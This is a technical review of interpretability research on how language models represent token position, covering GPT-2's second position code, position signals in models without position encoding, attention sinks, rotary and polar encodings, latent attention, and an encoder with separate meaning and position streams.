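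Adler and colleagues then removed the 20 main directions of the new code from the five heads' outputs while GPT-2 was running, leaving the original position vector in the running sum. The loss rose by 0.0117 nats, which is about a 1.2% increase in perplexity. As a control, they removed the same directions from second-layer heads that do not write position into them, and the loss rose by only 0.0003 nats. The paper reports the first increase as 38 times the control.

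That control is weak because those heads put little into these directions. A second control removed 20 random directions and raised the loss by 0.0011, about one eleventh as much as the real ablation. This comparison also favours the real ablation, because 20 random directions hold on average 2.6% of a vector's squared length, whereas the 20 chosen ones captured 88% of the variance in the position signal. Removing an equally large non-positional part of the same heads' outputs would better show how much of the damage is due to losing position.

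The pattern of damage does suggest a link to position. The loss rose by 0.028 for tokens inside numbers and by 0.016 for tokens that begin a word. It hardly changed for punctuation and fell slightly for tokens that continue a word. The ablation changed attention patterns most in the third layer and less in each later one, so the new code seems to be used mainly by heads soon after it appears.

The labels for individual heads remain open to debate. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) surveyed GPT-2's heads by breaking their outputs into interpretable features, and described one of these five heads as tracking long-range context. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a signal for a token's distance from the start of a text could also look like a response to long context.

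### Near-orthogonal or entangled

Adler and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 needs a second code because the first is "entangled with token content in the same residual directions". This seems to conflict with the input tables, where words barely use the main position directions.

The conflict is smaller than it looks because only one side of it is a measurement. The other is an explanation that Adler and colleagues explicitly offer as an interpretation. They measured how little the new code overlaps with the old one, but not how much word information lies in the old code's directions.

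The two claims may also concern different stages of the model. The near-orthogonality holds for the embedding tables, before any processing. By the time a second-layer head reads the running sum, the first layer has added its attention and feed-forward outputs. If those outputs put word information into the original position directions, word and position could be entangled there despite being well separated at the input. One could test this by measuring how much of the running sum's variation in the position directions depends on the word between the first two layers. Song and Zhong's cosine of about 0.05 between position and context means suggests that position and context stay fairly well separated in GPT-2's deeper layers, but context means describe whole texts, not individual words.

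Layer normalisation mildly entangles meaning and position even at the input, because it makes the length of each position vector depend on the word, as Kamoda and colleagues showed. Cosine similarity cannot detect this because it ignores length, but the change in length would affect an attention head that measures position by projecting onto a fixed direction.

Gibson expects models to limit this problem by keeping any position code that arises in later layers at a nearly constant length. The new code does not fit this prediction well. In the three heads that attend to the start marker, the signal along the main direction goes from positive to negative through the text, so its length is smallest in the middle. The combined length of all the position signals could still be steadier than the length of any single head's signal.

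It is also unclear whether the new code is cleaner than the old one. Adler and colleagues describe the heads' outputs as position and almost nothing else, because position explains 90–99% of the variance. But they calculated this percentage after subtracting each head's average output for the current token, which removes any constant information about the word. The original input would also look almost purely positional by this measure, because subtracting the average for "dog" from "dog" plus a position vector leaves only position. The high percentage does show that position affects the heads' outputs in much the same way for different words.

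The ablation does not settle the question either. Later heads were trained with the second code present, so removing it would hurt their performance even if the first code were perfectly separate from the words. Another possible explanation is that the second code is more convenient, because attention can stretch some parts of the position scale and compress others.

The second code matters to anyone who wants to remove position from GPT-2's hidden states, whatever the reason for it. Subtracting the original position vector or deleting the helix directions would leave most of the second code in place. Subtracting the position mean should work better, because the mean includes the average effect of position from every component. It would still miss the part of the feed-forward network's response to position that varies from word to word.

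## TinyLlama models trained without position vectors

GPT-2 builds its second position code from the position vectors in its input. A causal model without such vectors starts with no position signal but still develops one. Haviv and colleagues trained small probe networks to read position from each layer of their 1.3-billion-parameter model without position encoding. The probes did no better than chance at the start of the network, but they could read position within four layers. By the middle layer, they were about as accurate as probes on a model with learned position embeddings. The model's predictions also depended on token order, since shuffling the tokens before the one it had to predict raised its average loss from about 4 to about 11.

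Dong and colleagues went further by removing and replacing the position signal in running models.

### How the causal mask creates a position signal

The causal mask gives each position a different set of tokens to draw on, but this makes positions different only if the tokens differ. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model without position encoding gives the same output at every position if all its input tokens are identical. This is because attention averages vectors, and the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are. The position signal in such a model therefore depends on variety in the text, whereas GPT-2's position table adds the same vectors to any text.

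One possible signal of position is the size of the attention output. If a head spreads its attention evenly over n value vectors whose entries are independent with variance 1, the entries of its output have variance 1/n. The variance therefore falls from 1 at the first position to 0.01 at the hundredth. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, found this pattern in an untrained transformer. When they fed it random vectors, a small probe could still recover the positions. The signal survives layer normalisation because the model first adds the attention output to the token's own vector. Normalisation removes differences in overall size but preserves the proportion between the two, which changes with position.

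This variance signal weakens quickly as the text goes on, like the counting signal that Haviv and colleagues conjectured. BERT-type models cannot use it because every token can attend to the whole text, so the variance is the same at all positions. Chi and colleagues still found the predicted pattern in the lowest layer of a trained causal model, but higher layers departed from it.

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) proposes a second signal, the similarity between nearby hidden states. The fifth token attends to the same four tokens as the fourth, plus itself. If each token attends equally to itself and every earlier token, and the value vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the outputs at positions m and n have a cosine similarity of √(m/n), where n is the later position. This is 0.89 for positions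 4 and 5, and 0.71 for positions 4 and 8.

Zuo and colleagues tested whether nearby tokens have more similar hidden states in small six-layer models, using tasks such as adding numbers and reversing strings of digits. They compared each token with pairs of earlier tokens and counted how often the nearer one had the more similar hidden state, which would happen half the time by chance. In untrained networks, the proportion was close to 0.5 for the static embeddings but at least 0.97 after the first layer. In trained networks, it was between 0.80 and 0.95 after the first layer and between 0.76 and 0.85 after the last. The pattern did not appear when tokens could attend in both directions.

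Vector size was a less reliable guide in the trained models, where its last-layer score ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 depending on the task. Zuo and colleagues think neither signal can fully explain how their models solved tasks that require exact positions. They tested inputs of only about 9 to 32 tokens.

Position means can miss both signals. Dong and colleagues show that if a head spreads its attention evenly, its average output over many texts is the same at every position. The outputs vary less at later positions, but around the same average. The position means differ only if some tokens systematically attract more attention than others, or if every text begins with the same marker.

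For example, suppose each token has a value of 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a head attends only to tokens with a value of 1 if there are any. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output averages 0 over many texts. A 1 is available to the second token three quarters of the time, so its output averages 0.5. The average is 0.75 at the third position, 0.88 at the fourth, and above 0.99 from the eighth onwards. Dong and colleagues simulated a weaker preference on 10,000 random sequences, with and without rotary encoding. The average again changed quickly at the first few positions and then levelled off.

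After the first layer of the TinyLlama models, only the first few positions had distinct means, as in Llama-3-8B. By the seventh layer, the means were spread evenly over all positions. Once the first few tokens are recognisable, heads in later layers can turn the attention these tokens receive into a position signal, as some of GPT-2's heads do with the start marker. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* gives a mathematical reason to expect such an effect even with rotary encoding. Rotary encoding can favour nearby tokens within a layer, but over many layers the causal mask increases the influence of early tokens.

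Dong and colleagues traced how the signal spread in a variant without position encoding in which each token attended only to the most recent 512 tokens. After the first layer, again only the initial positions had distinct means. Each further layer added about 512 more positions, as we would expect if the signal travels from the first tokens one window at a time.

### Removing position from the first four tokens

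Dong and colleagues started from a TinyLlama checkpoint trained with rotary encoding and trained each variant on another 50 billion tokens, using texts of 2,048 tokens. Their "positional vector" is the average at each position over 32,000 text samples, so it equals the overall average plus the position mean. Their "semantic vector" is what remains after subtracting the positional vector.

To find out where later tokens get their position signal, they removed parts of the value vectors of tokens 1 to 4 or of tokens 4 to 256. The table gives the resulting perplexities.

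| Part removed | No encoding, tokens 1–4 | No encoding, tokens 4–256 | Rotary, tokens 1–4 | Rotary, tokens 4–256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.56 | 7.56 | 6.06 | 6.06 |
| Whole value vector | Over 1,000 | 8.97 | 11.98 | 6.44 |
| Positional vector | Over 1,000 | 13.36 | 12.28 | 6.24 |
| Position mean only | Over 1,000 | 10.23 | Over 1,000 | 6.11 |
| Semantic vector | 8.20 | 10.55 | 6.63 | 6.85 |

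Removing the positional vectors of the first four tokens stops the model trained without position encoding from working, but it still works after the same change to about 250 later tokens. Removing the first four also alters the positional vectors after token 256, whose average cosine similarity to the originals is then −0.18, compared with 0.9985 after removing the first four tokens' semantic vectors. This is strong evidence that later tokens get their position signal from the first few.

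This result is not evidence that position matters more than meaning in general. Four words at the start of a text usually contribute little to predictions hundreds of tokens later, so losing their semantic vectors should do little harm. For tokens 4 to 256, removing the position mean does about as much damage as removing the semantic vector.

The results for those tokens also suggest that the two parts are not fully independent. In the variant without position encoding, removing the whole value vector raises perplexity to 8.97, a smaller increase than removing only the positional or only the semantic vector causes. This is probably because either part alone is unlike anything later layers received in training, whereas removing the whole vector is similar to paying less attention to the token.

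The rotary variant can still calculate the distance between tokens after losing the early positional vectors, and its perplexity only doubles. But removing just the position mean, which takes away less, raises perplexity above 1,000. Very small value vectors at the early tokens could explain this. Suppose the overall average is 1 and the first token's value is 0.1, so its position mean is −0.9. Removing the whole value leaves 0, but removing only the position mean leaves 0.1 − (−0.9) = 1. A head that gives this token 60% of its attention would then receive 0.6 from it instead of 0.06. If so, the model fails because the change adds a large unwanted vector, and the result is weak evidence of how much the model needs position.

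The similarity measure has a related weakness. After the early positional vectors were removed, the rotary variant's later ones still had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with their original values. But both sets contain the overall average, which could account for much of that similarity even if the differences between positions had changed.

Another concern is that the variant without position encoding may have kept attention patterns it learned with rotary encoding. Gelberg and colleagues found that a model trained for 14,000 steps with rotary encoding and then 2,000 without it reached a lower perplexity than one trained for all 16,000 steps without it. Dong and colleagues also trained a model from scratch without position encoding. Removing the early positional vectors raised its perplexity from 11.03 to 263.53, while removing the early semantic vectors raised it only to 11.66. The main result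 therefore does not depend on the rotary checkpoint.

In larger rotary models, the contrast is much less clear:

| Model | Unchanged | No early positional vectors | No early semantic vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.74 | 17.20 | 17.60 |
| Yi-9B | 7.08 | 37.92 | 42.27 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.97 | 9.51 | 8.09 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on semantic information. But the averages may also describe the early tokens in Llama-3 and Yi poorly. If a token has a tiny value vector in some texts and an ordinary one in others, its average lies in between, and the semantic vector has to correct it in every text. Removing that correction would then harm the model even if the correction had nothing to do with meaning.

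### Position means and attention sinks

The first tokens are also where attention sinks form, so the ablations may have removed more than a position signal. To examine this link, Dong and colleagues removed the positional vectors from queries and keys instead of values. Attention to the initial tokens fell sharply in both the rotary variant and the one without positional encoding. Removing the position means alone had the same effect.

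The change also stopped attention from falling with distance in the variant without encoding. In the rotary variant, it made attention more even across distances, although the rotations were still in place. The published plots show one head in the fifth layer, and Dong and colleagues report similar results in many others.

They conclude that position information in the initial tokens probably causes sinks. Other experiments suggest that a sink can depend on a particular token instead. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the start marker to the ninth place in Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, a strong sink appeared there. Replacing the marker with a random uncommon token nearly eliminated the sink at the first position in the Llama model. But Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the sink in GPT-2 depended on the first position vector and hardly at all on the token.

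Training seems to determine which cue a model uses. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token? (2025)* reports that if a start marker always comes first in training, removing it later also removes the sink. Models trained without a marker still formed a sink at the first token, though a slightly weaker one. *Attention Needs to Focus (2026)* found that a fixed token placed second during training became the sink, but one placed 16 or more tokens into the text did not. It concludes that models use the variance of a token's value vector and hidden state to identify the sink token. This connects sinks to the signal Chi and colleagues described, because the causal mask gives the first token an unusual variance whatever the word is.

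A start marker also makes it impossible to separate position from word at the first place in the text. The marker's hidden state is the same in every text, so its semantic vector is zero, and removing its "positional vector" deletes all the model's information about that token, including which token it is.

The early tokens could therefore matter because they anchor the position signal or because heads can harmlessly put unneeded attention on them. The two TinyLlama variants help to distinguish these roles, because both have attention sinks but only the rotary variant has another source of position information. Deleting the early value vectors doubles the rotary variant's perplexity and ruins the other model, so most of the damage to the other model probably comes from losing position information. The comparison is not decisive, because the sinks' value vectors may also differ in size between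 the two models.

### Stretching the position signal

Dong and colleagues also used positional vectors to let the model handle longer texts. Unaided, the variant without positional encoding fails soon after the 2,048-token length it was trained on. Its positional vectors quickly change into ones that did not occur in training, and its attention sinks disappear.

The method replaces the positional vectors at the fourth layer with a stretched version of the familiar ones. To double the usable length, it gives position 1,005 roughly the vector of position 505, and position 1,006 a vector halfway between those of 505 and 506. The first four tokens keep their vectors because later vectors depend on them. The method also multiplies the new vectors by a constant, because the effect of the stretching would otherwise weaken in later layers. It does not change the semantic vectors at that layer or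 the model's weights.

The table gives perplexities on PG-19, a collection of books. Attention scaling, an earlier method for models without position encoding, multiplies all query-key scores by a constant. Dynamic NTK changes the rotation speeds in rotary encoding.

| Model and method | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encoding, unchanged | 11.92 | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
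| No encoding, stretched 2 times | 13.54 | 15.58 | Not reported |
| No encoding, stretched 5 times | 28.15 | 47.65 | 73.79 |
| No encoding, scores × 1.2 | 17.03 | 17.05 | Over 1,000 |
| No encoding, scores × 1.3 | 32.07 | 43.84 | 46.59 |
| Rotary, unchanged | 10.17 | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Rotary, Dynamic NTK | 10.17 | 10.45 | 28.58 |

Stretching the position component by a factor of two makes an otherwise unusable model work at 4,096 tokens. It also reduced perplexity at that length from 110.7 to 29.5 in the model trained from scratch. The researchers changed only the position component, and the model still processed the rest of the hidden state well enough to keep predicting text. Measurements of angles and dimensions could not have established this.

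The separation is still imperfect. Even at 2,048 tokens, a length the original model already handles, stretching by a factor of two raises perplexity from 11.92 to 13.54, and stretching by a factor of five raises it to 28.15. Some of this increase may come from imprecise interpolation, which becomes less accurate in later layers. Dong and colleagues also chose the layer and the constants partly by their effect on perplexity, so these results reflect some tuning.

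Low perplexity doesn't show that a model uses the whole text, because most words are predictable from those shortly before them. Gelberg and colleagues tested a rotary model extended with YaRN, another method that changes the rotation speeds. The model kept a steady perplexity on texts twice its training length, but it could not retrieve information from far back. Its results were close to those of a model that received only the last part of the text. Dong and colleagues tested their extended models only on perplexity, so we do not know whether stretched position vectors help with retrieval.

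Two of the unmodified variants had stable perplexity up to 8,192 tokens, and both kept similar positional vectors beyond the training length. One had no position encoding and a window of 80 tokens. TinyLlama has 22 layers, so the first tokens can influence at most 80 × 22, or 1,760, positions. Later positions all share the same average, which had already occurred in training. In the variant with a window of 512 and no encoding, this influence can extend over 11,000 positions, so the averages keep changing past position 2,048, and the variant failed on longer texts. Doubling its window and slightly increasing its scores stretched the positional signal without replacing any vectors, and perplexity at 4,096 tokens fell from 713.51 to 14.10.

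### Newer models with local attention

Some recent models leave out position encoding only in certain layers. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, alternates between layers that attend to the whole text without position encoding and layers that favour recent tokens. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) explains how the layers without position encoding can still detect the distance between tokens.

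They start from the fact that the similarity signal Zuo and colleagues found fades in long texts. When each token attends evenly to all the text so far, the outputs at positions 32 and 64 have a cosine of 0.71, but those at positions 968 and 1,000, also 32 apart, have a cosine of 0.98. If a layer instead averages over the latest w tokens, two outputs d positions apart share w − d tokens, and their cosine is about 1 − d/w. With a window of 128 tokens, outputs 32 positions apart have a cosine of about 0.75 anywhere in the text after the first window.

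Dawes and colleagues trained models with up to 350 million parameters that alternate windowed layers with layers that attend to the whole text. Nearby hidden states were already more similar than distant ones before training, and training widened the difference. In the layers without position encoding, the query-key scores hardly depended on distance at first but soon became higher for nearby tokens. Models with smaller windows, which make the similarity fall more steeply with distance, predicted text better.

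Position means can't easily describe this kind of position signal. Puvvada and colleagues (2025), cited by Dawes and colleagues, found that probes could recover absolute position from models with no position encoding in any layer, but not from models that alternated layers without encoding and layers with windowed attention. If hidden states contain no absolute position, their averages should be nearly the same at every position, and subtracting them would remove almost nothing. The similarity between neighbours would remain in what Dong and colleagues call the semantic vector.

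## Rotary models, where word and position are multiplied

Most current large language models use rotary encoding, which multiplies position by content in the query-key score. So the score may not split into a word part and a position part, even when the hidden states do.

### The score for one pair of numbers

A rotary head rotates pairs of numbers, and we can picture each pair as an arrow on a plane. Suppose one arrow in the query has length a and angle α, and the matching arrow in the key has length b and angle β. These four values come from the two tokens' hidden states, so they represent content. If both arrows turn by an angle θ per position, the query at position i has angle α + iθ, and the key at position j has angle β + jθ.

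The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If n = i − j is the distance between the tokens, this pair of numbers adds the following amount to the score:

ab cos(β − α − nθ)

Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025) derive the same expression in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*. In this expression, content affects the score through the lengths a and b, which set how strong the match can be, and through the angles α and β, which set the distance at which it is strongest.

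Expanding the cosine separates the factors, as *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) does:

ab cos(β − α) cos(nθ) + ab sin(β − α) sin(nθ)

The factors ab cos(β − α) and ab sin(β − α) depend only on content, while cos(nθ) and sin(nθ) depend only on distance. Each distance factor multiplies a content factor, so no term depends on distance alone.

For example, let θ be 30 degrees and all lengths be 1. The query comes from "barked". The key for "dog" is 60 degrees ahead of it, and the key for "the" is 60 degrees behind. Without rotation, both keys would score 0.5. With rotation, the scores depend on how far back each word is:

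| Distance | "dog" | "the" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 1.50 |

A distance of two tokens raises the score for "dog" from 0.5 to 1 and lowers the score for "the" from 0.5 to −0.5. If the score were a word term plus a distance term, as it is with ALiBi and T5's biases, the distance term would cancel in the last column and the difference would be the same in every row.

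### Why splitting the hidden states is not enough

If every hidden state is exactly a word part plus a position part, the score still expands into the four terms used for BERT and GPT-2, but the head's fixed matrix W becomes W(n), which changes with distance. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this formula in which a distance factor multiplies all four terms. Subtracting the position part from both hidden states would remove three of the terms, but the word-word term would still depend on distance.

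Rotary heads are harder to describe because, as Gibson points out, a head can attend more to one word than another at some positions and less at others. In principle, a head could attend to copies of the current token at even positions and to the tokens that followed those copies at odd ones. A preliminary look at the Pythia models did not rule out such behaviour.

The coupling matters less for pairs that rotate slowly. With the original settings and 64 numbers per head, the fastest pair turns by 57 degrees per token and the slowest by about 0.008 degrees. If the example used the slowest pair, a distance of 100 tokens would change the score for "dog" only from 0.50 to 0.51. A head that relies on slow pairs can therefore compare content almost independently of distance, at least in short texts.

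Rotary encoding may also change how much a model relies on position information in its hidden states. Gu and colleagues trained six-layer transformers to report the distance between two trigger words. In a model that used only added position vectors, removing those vectors from any layer reduced accuracy more than removing random vectors of the same length. In a model that also used rotary encoding, this difference disappeared after the second layer.

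Gu and colleagues' experiment is evidence that later layers stopped depending on those particular vectors. It doesn't establish their broader conclusion that rotary encoding suppresses position directions in the hidden states, because the model could have rewritten the position signal in other directions, as GPT-2 does in its second and third layers.

### Heads that follow position and heads that follow content

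A rotary head can still come close to using only position or only content. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, which introduced the distinction between positional and symbolic heads, proves that a head can be both on the same text only if it gives all earlier tokens equal scores.

To measure how real heads behave, the researchers swapped blocks of text and compared the attention to each block before and after. Suppose a head gives two blocks attention of 0.3 and 0.1. The head followed position if the first place still gets 0.3 after the swap, and content if the 0.3 moves with the text. The researchers used cosine similarity to turn this into a positional score and a symbolic score, which measures how closely the head follows content. Because of how cosine similarity works, the two scores are not fully distinct. In this example, a head that follows position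 perfectly has a positional score of 1 and a symbolic score of 0.6.

The researchers tested Gemma 2 2B (2024) on 256 sentences of the form "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. Heads in early layers were mostly positional, while those in late layers were more symbolic. When the researchers examined each rotary pair separately, slow pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast pairs behaved positionally. The fastest pairs often scored highly on both, which corresponds to nearly even attention. The balance also shifted depending on where the relevant sentence appeared in the list.

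The same researchers found support for the link with rotation speed by training one-layer models that each used a single speed. Models with slow rotation failed to find the item at a given position, and models with fast rotation failed to find the item that matched a given symbol. A third task was to find the latest of several matching items, which requires both content and position. No model with a single speed solved it, but a head with one unrotated pair and one rotated pair could.

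Studies of larger models found similar evidence. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) identified heads in Gemma 7B that attend to the current or previous token, and linked them to fast pairs. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) describes an experiment by Chiang and Yogatama on the heads in Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 that retrieve information from long texts. Masking these heads' slow dimensions sharply reduced accuracy on questions about long texts, while masking the fast ones did not.

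Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, followed the two kinds of head through training in a 12-layer rotary model with one head per layer, using two puzzles with the same structure. In one, each number is the number of places to jump back, and in the other, each letter identifies the earlier letter to jump to. By the time accuracy reached its maximum, the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The number puzzle required both kinds, while the letter puzzle required only symbolic heads.

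The symbolic solution to the letter puzzle stayed above 90% accuracy at 53 times the training length, whereas the model for the number puzzle barely worked on longer inputs. The geometry of a single rotary pair suggests why. To pick out one of n positions, the pair must not complete a full turn within the text, so θ can be at most 360/n degrees. If all vectors have length 1, the right position's score then exceeds its neighbour's by at most 1 − cos(360°/n). This margin is 0.076 for 16 positions and 0.002 for 100. Real heads combine many pairs, so their limit is less strict.

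Urrutia and colleagues found the same contrast in GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning turned off. On one-jump versions with 100 symbols, accuracy was below 10% for numbers and above 65% for letters. These models' internals are not public, so the test cannot show that rotary encoding is the cause.

Positional work can also become concentrated in very few heads. In Gu and colleagues' distance task, removing one first-layer head from the rotary model reduced accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other head had almost no effect. The model did nearly as well when it was built with rotary encoding in only one or two heads. Gu and colleagues see this concentration as a bias of training rather than a clean division of labour. They did not find it when the same rotary model had to count trigger words, a task where position is irrelevant.

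Experiments with simple strings show that rotation can interfere with a model's use of content. Jerad and colleagues compared small rotary models with models that had no position encoding, measuring how long a string each could classify without errors. The rotary models did better at six of seven rotation speeds when the answer depended on the last symbol, but worse at all seven when it depended on the first symbol or on whether "ab" appeared anywhere.

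### Taking content out of the angle

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tried to undo the coupling with polar coordinate embeddings, which prevent content from affecting the angle. Each number in a query or key becomes the length of its own arrow, and position alone sets the arrow's direction. One component then contributes

ab cos(nθ − δ)

where δ is a learned offset that is the same for all words. The lengths must not be negative, because a negative length is equivalent to a half turn and would let content back into the angle. The method therefore passes each number through the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive.

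Within one component, distance now affects all words in the same proportion. If "dog" scores twice as much as "the" at one distance, it does so at every distance where the cosine is not zero. But a head adds up many components with different speeds. If "dog" has long arrows in the fast components and "the" has long arrows in the slow ones, their total scores change differently with distance. The method removes one kind of interaction between content and position, but each component still multiplies the two, so the score is not additive.

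The largest gain was on a task designed to require independent use of content and position. The model sees a string of 20 to 40 different letters, then one of those letters and an offset such as −3, and has to name the letter three places to its left. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained models on a million examples, with three runs per method:

| Position method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Polar coordinate embedding | 94.8% |
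| Rotary encoding on half the dimensions | 28.5% |
| ALiBi on half the heads | 27.4% |
| Rotary encoding | 11.2% |
| Learned position vectors | 10.1% |
| Sine and cosine vectors | 1.9% |

The difference between the polar and rotary models is far too large to be noise. But both methods that add position vectors to the input also failed, and neither uses rotation, so the coupling in rotary encoding cannot be the only thing that makes this task difficult. Leaving half the dimensions unrotated allows matching on content alone, but it helped only a little, perhaps because the other half still had the coupling.

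The gains on ordinary text were much smaller. Perplexity fell by about 1.0% (from 21.55 to 21.33) in a model with 124 million parameters, 1.7% (from 18.88 to 18.55) at 253 million, and 2.5% (from 15.85 to 15.45) at 774 million. Average accuracy on six language tasks rose by 0.9, 0.02 and 0.7 percentage points, respectively. The polar models' perplexity also stayed largely stable on texts ten times their training length, where the rotary models deteriorated badly.

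It is doubtful that decoupling explains the lower perplexity. When the researchers replaced softplus with a function that sets negative numbers to zero, the lengths were still never negative, so content could not affect the angle. But perplexity rose to 21.55 and 18.90 in the two smaller models, about the same as with rotary encoding. The choice of function evidently matters and may account for much of the gain.

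Coupling content and position can even be useful. Rotary encoding was the most accurate of the six methods that Gu and colleagues compared on their distance task, which also requires a model to combine words with positions. The results differ from those on the letter task possibly because Gu and colleagues' model only had to learn how far apart two trigger words were, whereas the letter task pairs any letter with any offset. Their comparison did not include polar embeddings, so we do not know whether polar embeddings would have been more accurate than rotary encoding.

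### Latent attention

Multi-head latent attention, introduced in DeepSeek-V2 (2024), computes part of the attention score without rotation. A model generating text normally stores a key and a value for every earlier token in every head. To save memory, latent attention instead stores one short compressed vector per token in each layer, from which the heads can reconstruct their keys and values.

Rotation would interfere with this. If U is the matrix that expands a compressed vector c into a key, the score q · (Uc) equals (Uᵀq) · c, so the model can apply Uᵀ to the query once and compare the result directly with every stored vector. Rotating the key would put a different matrix between q and U at each distance, so this shortcut would no longer work. DeepSeek's engineers therefore gave each token a second, small key that uses rotary encoding and is shared by all heads. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite,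 according to *Block-GTQ* (2026), the compressed vector has 512 numbers and the rotary key has 64.

*MLAfication* (2026) sets out the score as the sum of an unrotated term and a rotary term. The model computes the rotary query and key from the hidden states, so the rotary term still multiplies content by distance, and "position" is not an exact label for it. "Content" is not an exact label for the unrotated term either.

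The unrotated term can also carry position, since the probes that S and colleagues ran on their 114-million-parameter model found some in the compressed vector. At layer 12, they compared what linear probes could read from the compressed vector, which has 128 numbers, and from the full hidden state, which has 512:

| Property | Compressed vector | Full hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token refers to a character | 95.5% | 95.5% |
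| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Which token it is | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Which of 16 stretches of text it is in | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Which token comes next | 19.7% | 40.1% |

The full hidden state predicts position 31 percentage points better than the 6.25% expected from guessing. The compressed vector keeps half that advantage, 15.5 points, though S and colleagues call its result near chance. Accuracy on the next token also falls by about half, so the compression does not remove position selectively. Even the full hidden state gives only a rough idea of position, so there was little to discard.

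The 95.5% for characters is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question has only two answers and always giving the more common one might already score well. S and colleagues trained a single model once and tested it on simple children's stories. They had no matching model with ordinary attention to compare it with. They acknowledge these limits and note that DeepSeek-V3 is more than 5,800 times larger.

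It is also unclear what the separate paths contribute to performance. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) suggests that they explain why latent attention outperformed ordinary attention in DeepSeek's tests, but notes that nobody had reported an ablation. Gu and colleagues' small models provide some evidence:

| Method | Distance between trigger words | Number of trigger words |
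|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 92.64% | 69.43% |
| No position encoding | 3.51% | 77.69% |
| Latent attention | 88.34% | 97.41% |

Latent attention did nearly as well as rotary encoding when position mattered and much better when it did not. It also spread the positional work over many heads. An unrotated path cannot fully explain the counting result, since the model without position encoding had only unrotated paths and scored almost 20 points lower. Some other feature of latent attention must have helped.

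### Evidence from larger models

Nobody appears to have published the same probes for a full-size DeepSeek model. The closest evidence comes from work on reducing memory use, which tests what models need from their stored vectors.

One way to test how much rotation a rotary model needs is to convert it to latent attention. In *Towards Economical Inference* (2025), a 135-million-parameter model lost 5.3 points of average benchmark accuracy when fine-tuned with no rotation, but only 0.5 points when it kept rotary encoding at a dimensionality of four. Most of its dimensions could therefore do without rotation, although the model is only slightly larger than the one S and colleagues probed.

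Fan (2026), in *VestigeKV*, studied a much larger model, the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear. This model has the two paths of latent attention but rotates neither, so the score between two hidden states is the same at any distance. Fan estimated what share of the tokens in a text could receive the highest score from some query. The share was 2.3–6.7% without rotation and 10.2–46.8% under rotary encoding. Some increase is expected because rotation makes a token's score vary with distance, but the size of the increase suggests that the coupling of word and position has a substantial effect in practice.

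Kimi Linear also shows that a path can carry something other than what it was designed for. The 64 numbers that would have held the rotary key came to indicate which tokens were important. When Fan used them to choose an eighth of the stored tokens for the model to attend to, the model could still find every fact hidden in a long text. The same method scored only 0.08 out of 1 on a latent-attention model with rotary encoding. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 also has two unrotated paths, according to *NVFP4-MLA* (2026), but Fan did not test whether its spare path indicates important tokens too.

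*Leyline* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp kept latent attention but DeepSeek-V4 replaced it. The new model merges the stored keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Such an entry has no single position, so a probe would have to test whether it preserves the order of the tokens inside it.

*SlimKV* (2026) ran a similar test on another method that summarises stretches of text. With rotary encoding removed from the summaries' keys, random sequences of characters could still be reconstructed from the summaries far more accurately than by guessing. Random characters have no grammar or topic that would reveal their order, so the summaries themselves must have contained some position information.

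## An encoder built with separate streams for meaning and position

Latent attention gives content its own term in the attention score, but the hidden state still holds content and position in one list of numbers. A stricter design would store them in separate lists throughout the model. *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (2023) describes a transformer in which position filled all 128 dimensions at the input but only three main ones after the encoder, and raises the question of whether concatenating content and position from the start would be more efficient than adding them.

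Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) built a model with separate streams for meaning and position in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*. They chose an encoder, the type of model BERT is, because it has no causal mask, which would be a second source of position information.

### Where the streams are separate and where they meet

Each token has a meaning vector of 720 numbers, which starts as its static embedding, and a position vector of 48 numbers, which starts as a row of a learned position table. Position gets only a sixteenth of the dimensions because Song and Zhong's results suggested that it needs few.

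Each attention head computes one score from the meaning vectors and another from the position vectors, using separate query and key matrices. It then adds the two scores and a learned distance bias like T5's, which has separate values for short distances and shared values for longer ones. Like TUPE and unlike DeBERTa, it leaves out cross terms between word and position. TUPE's position vectors are the same in every layer, while this encoder's change as the model processes the text.

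The model also normalises each stream separately, dividing it by a measure of its own size, so a large word vector does not shrink the position vector as it does in GPT-2.

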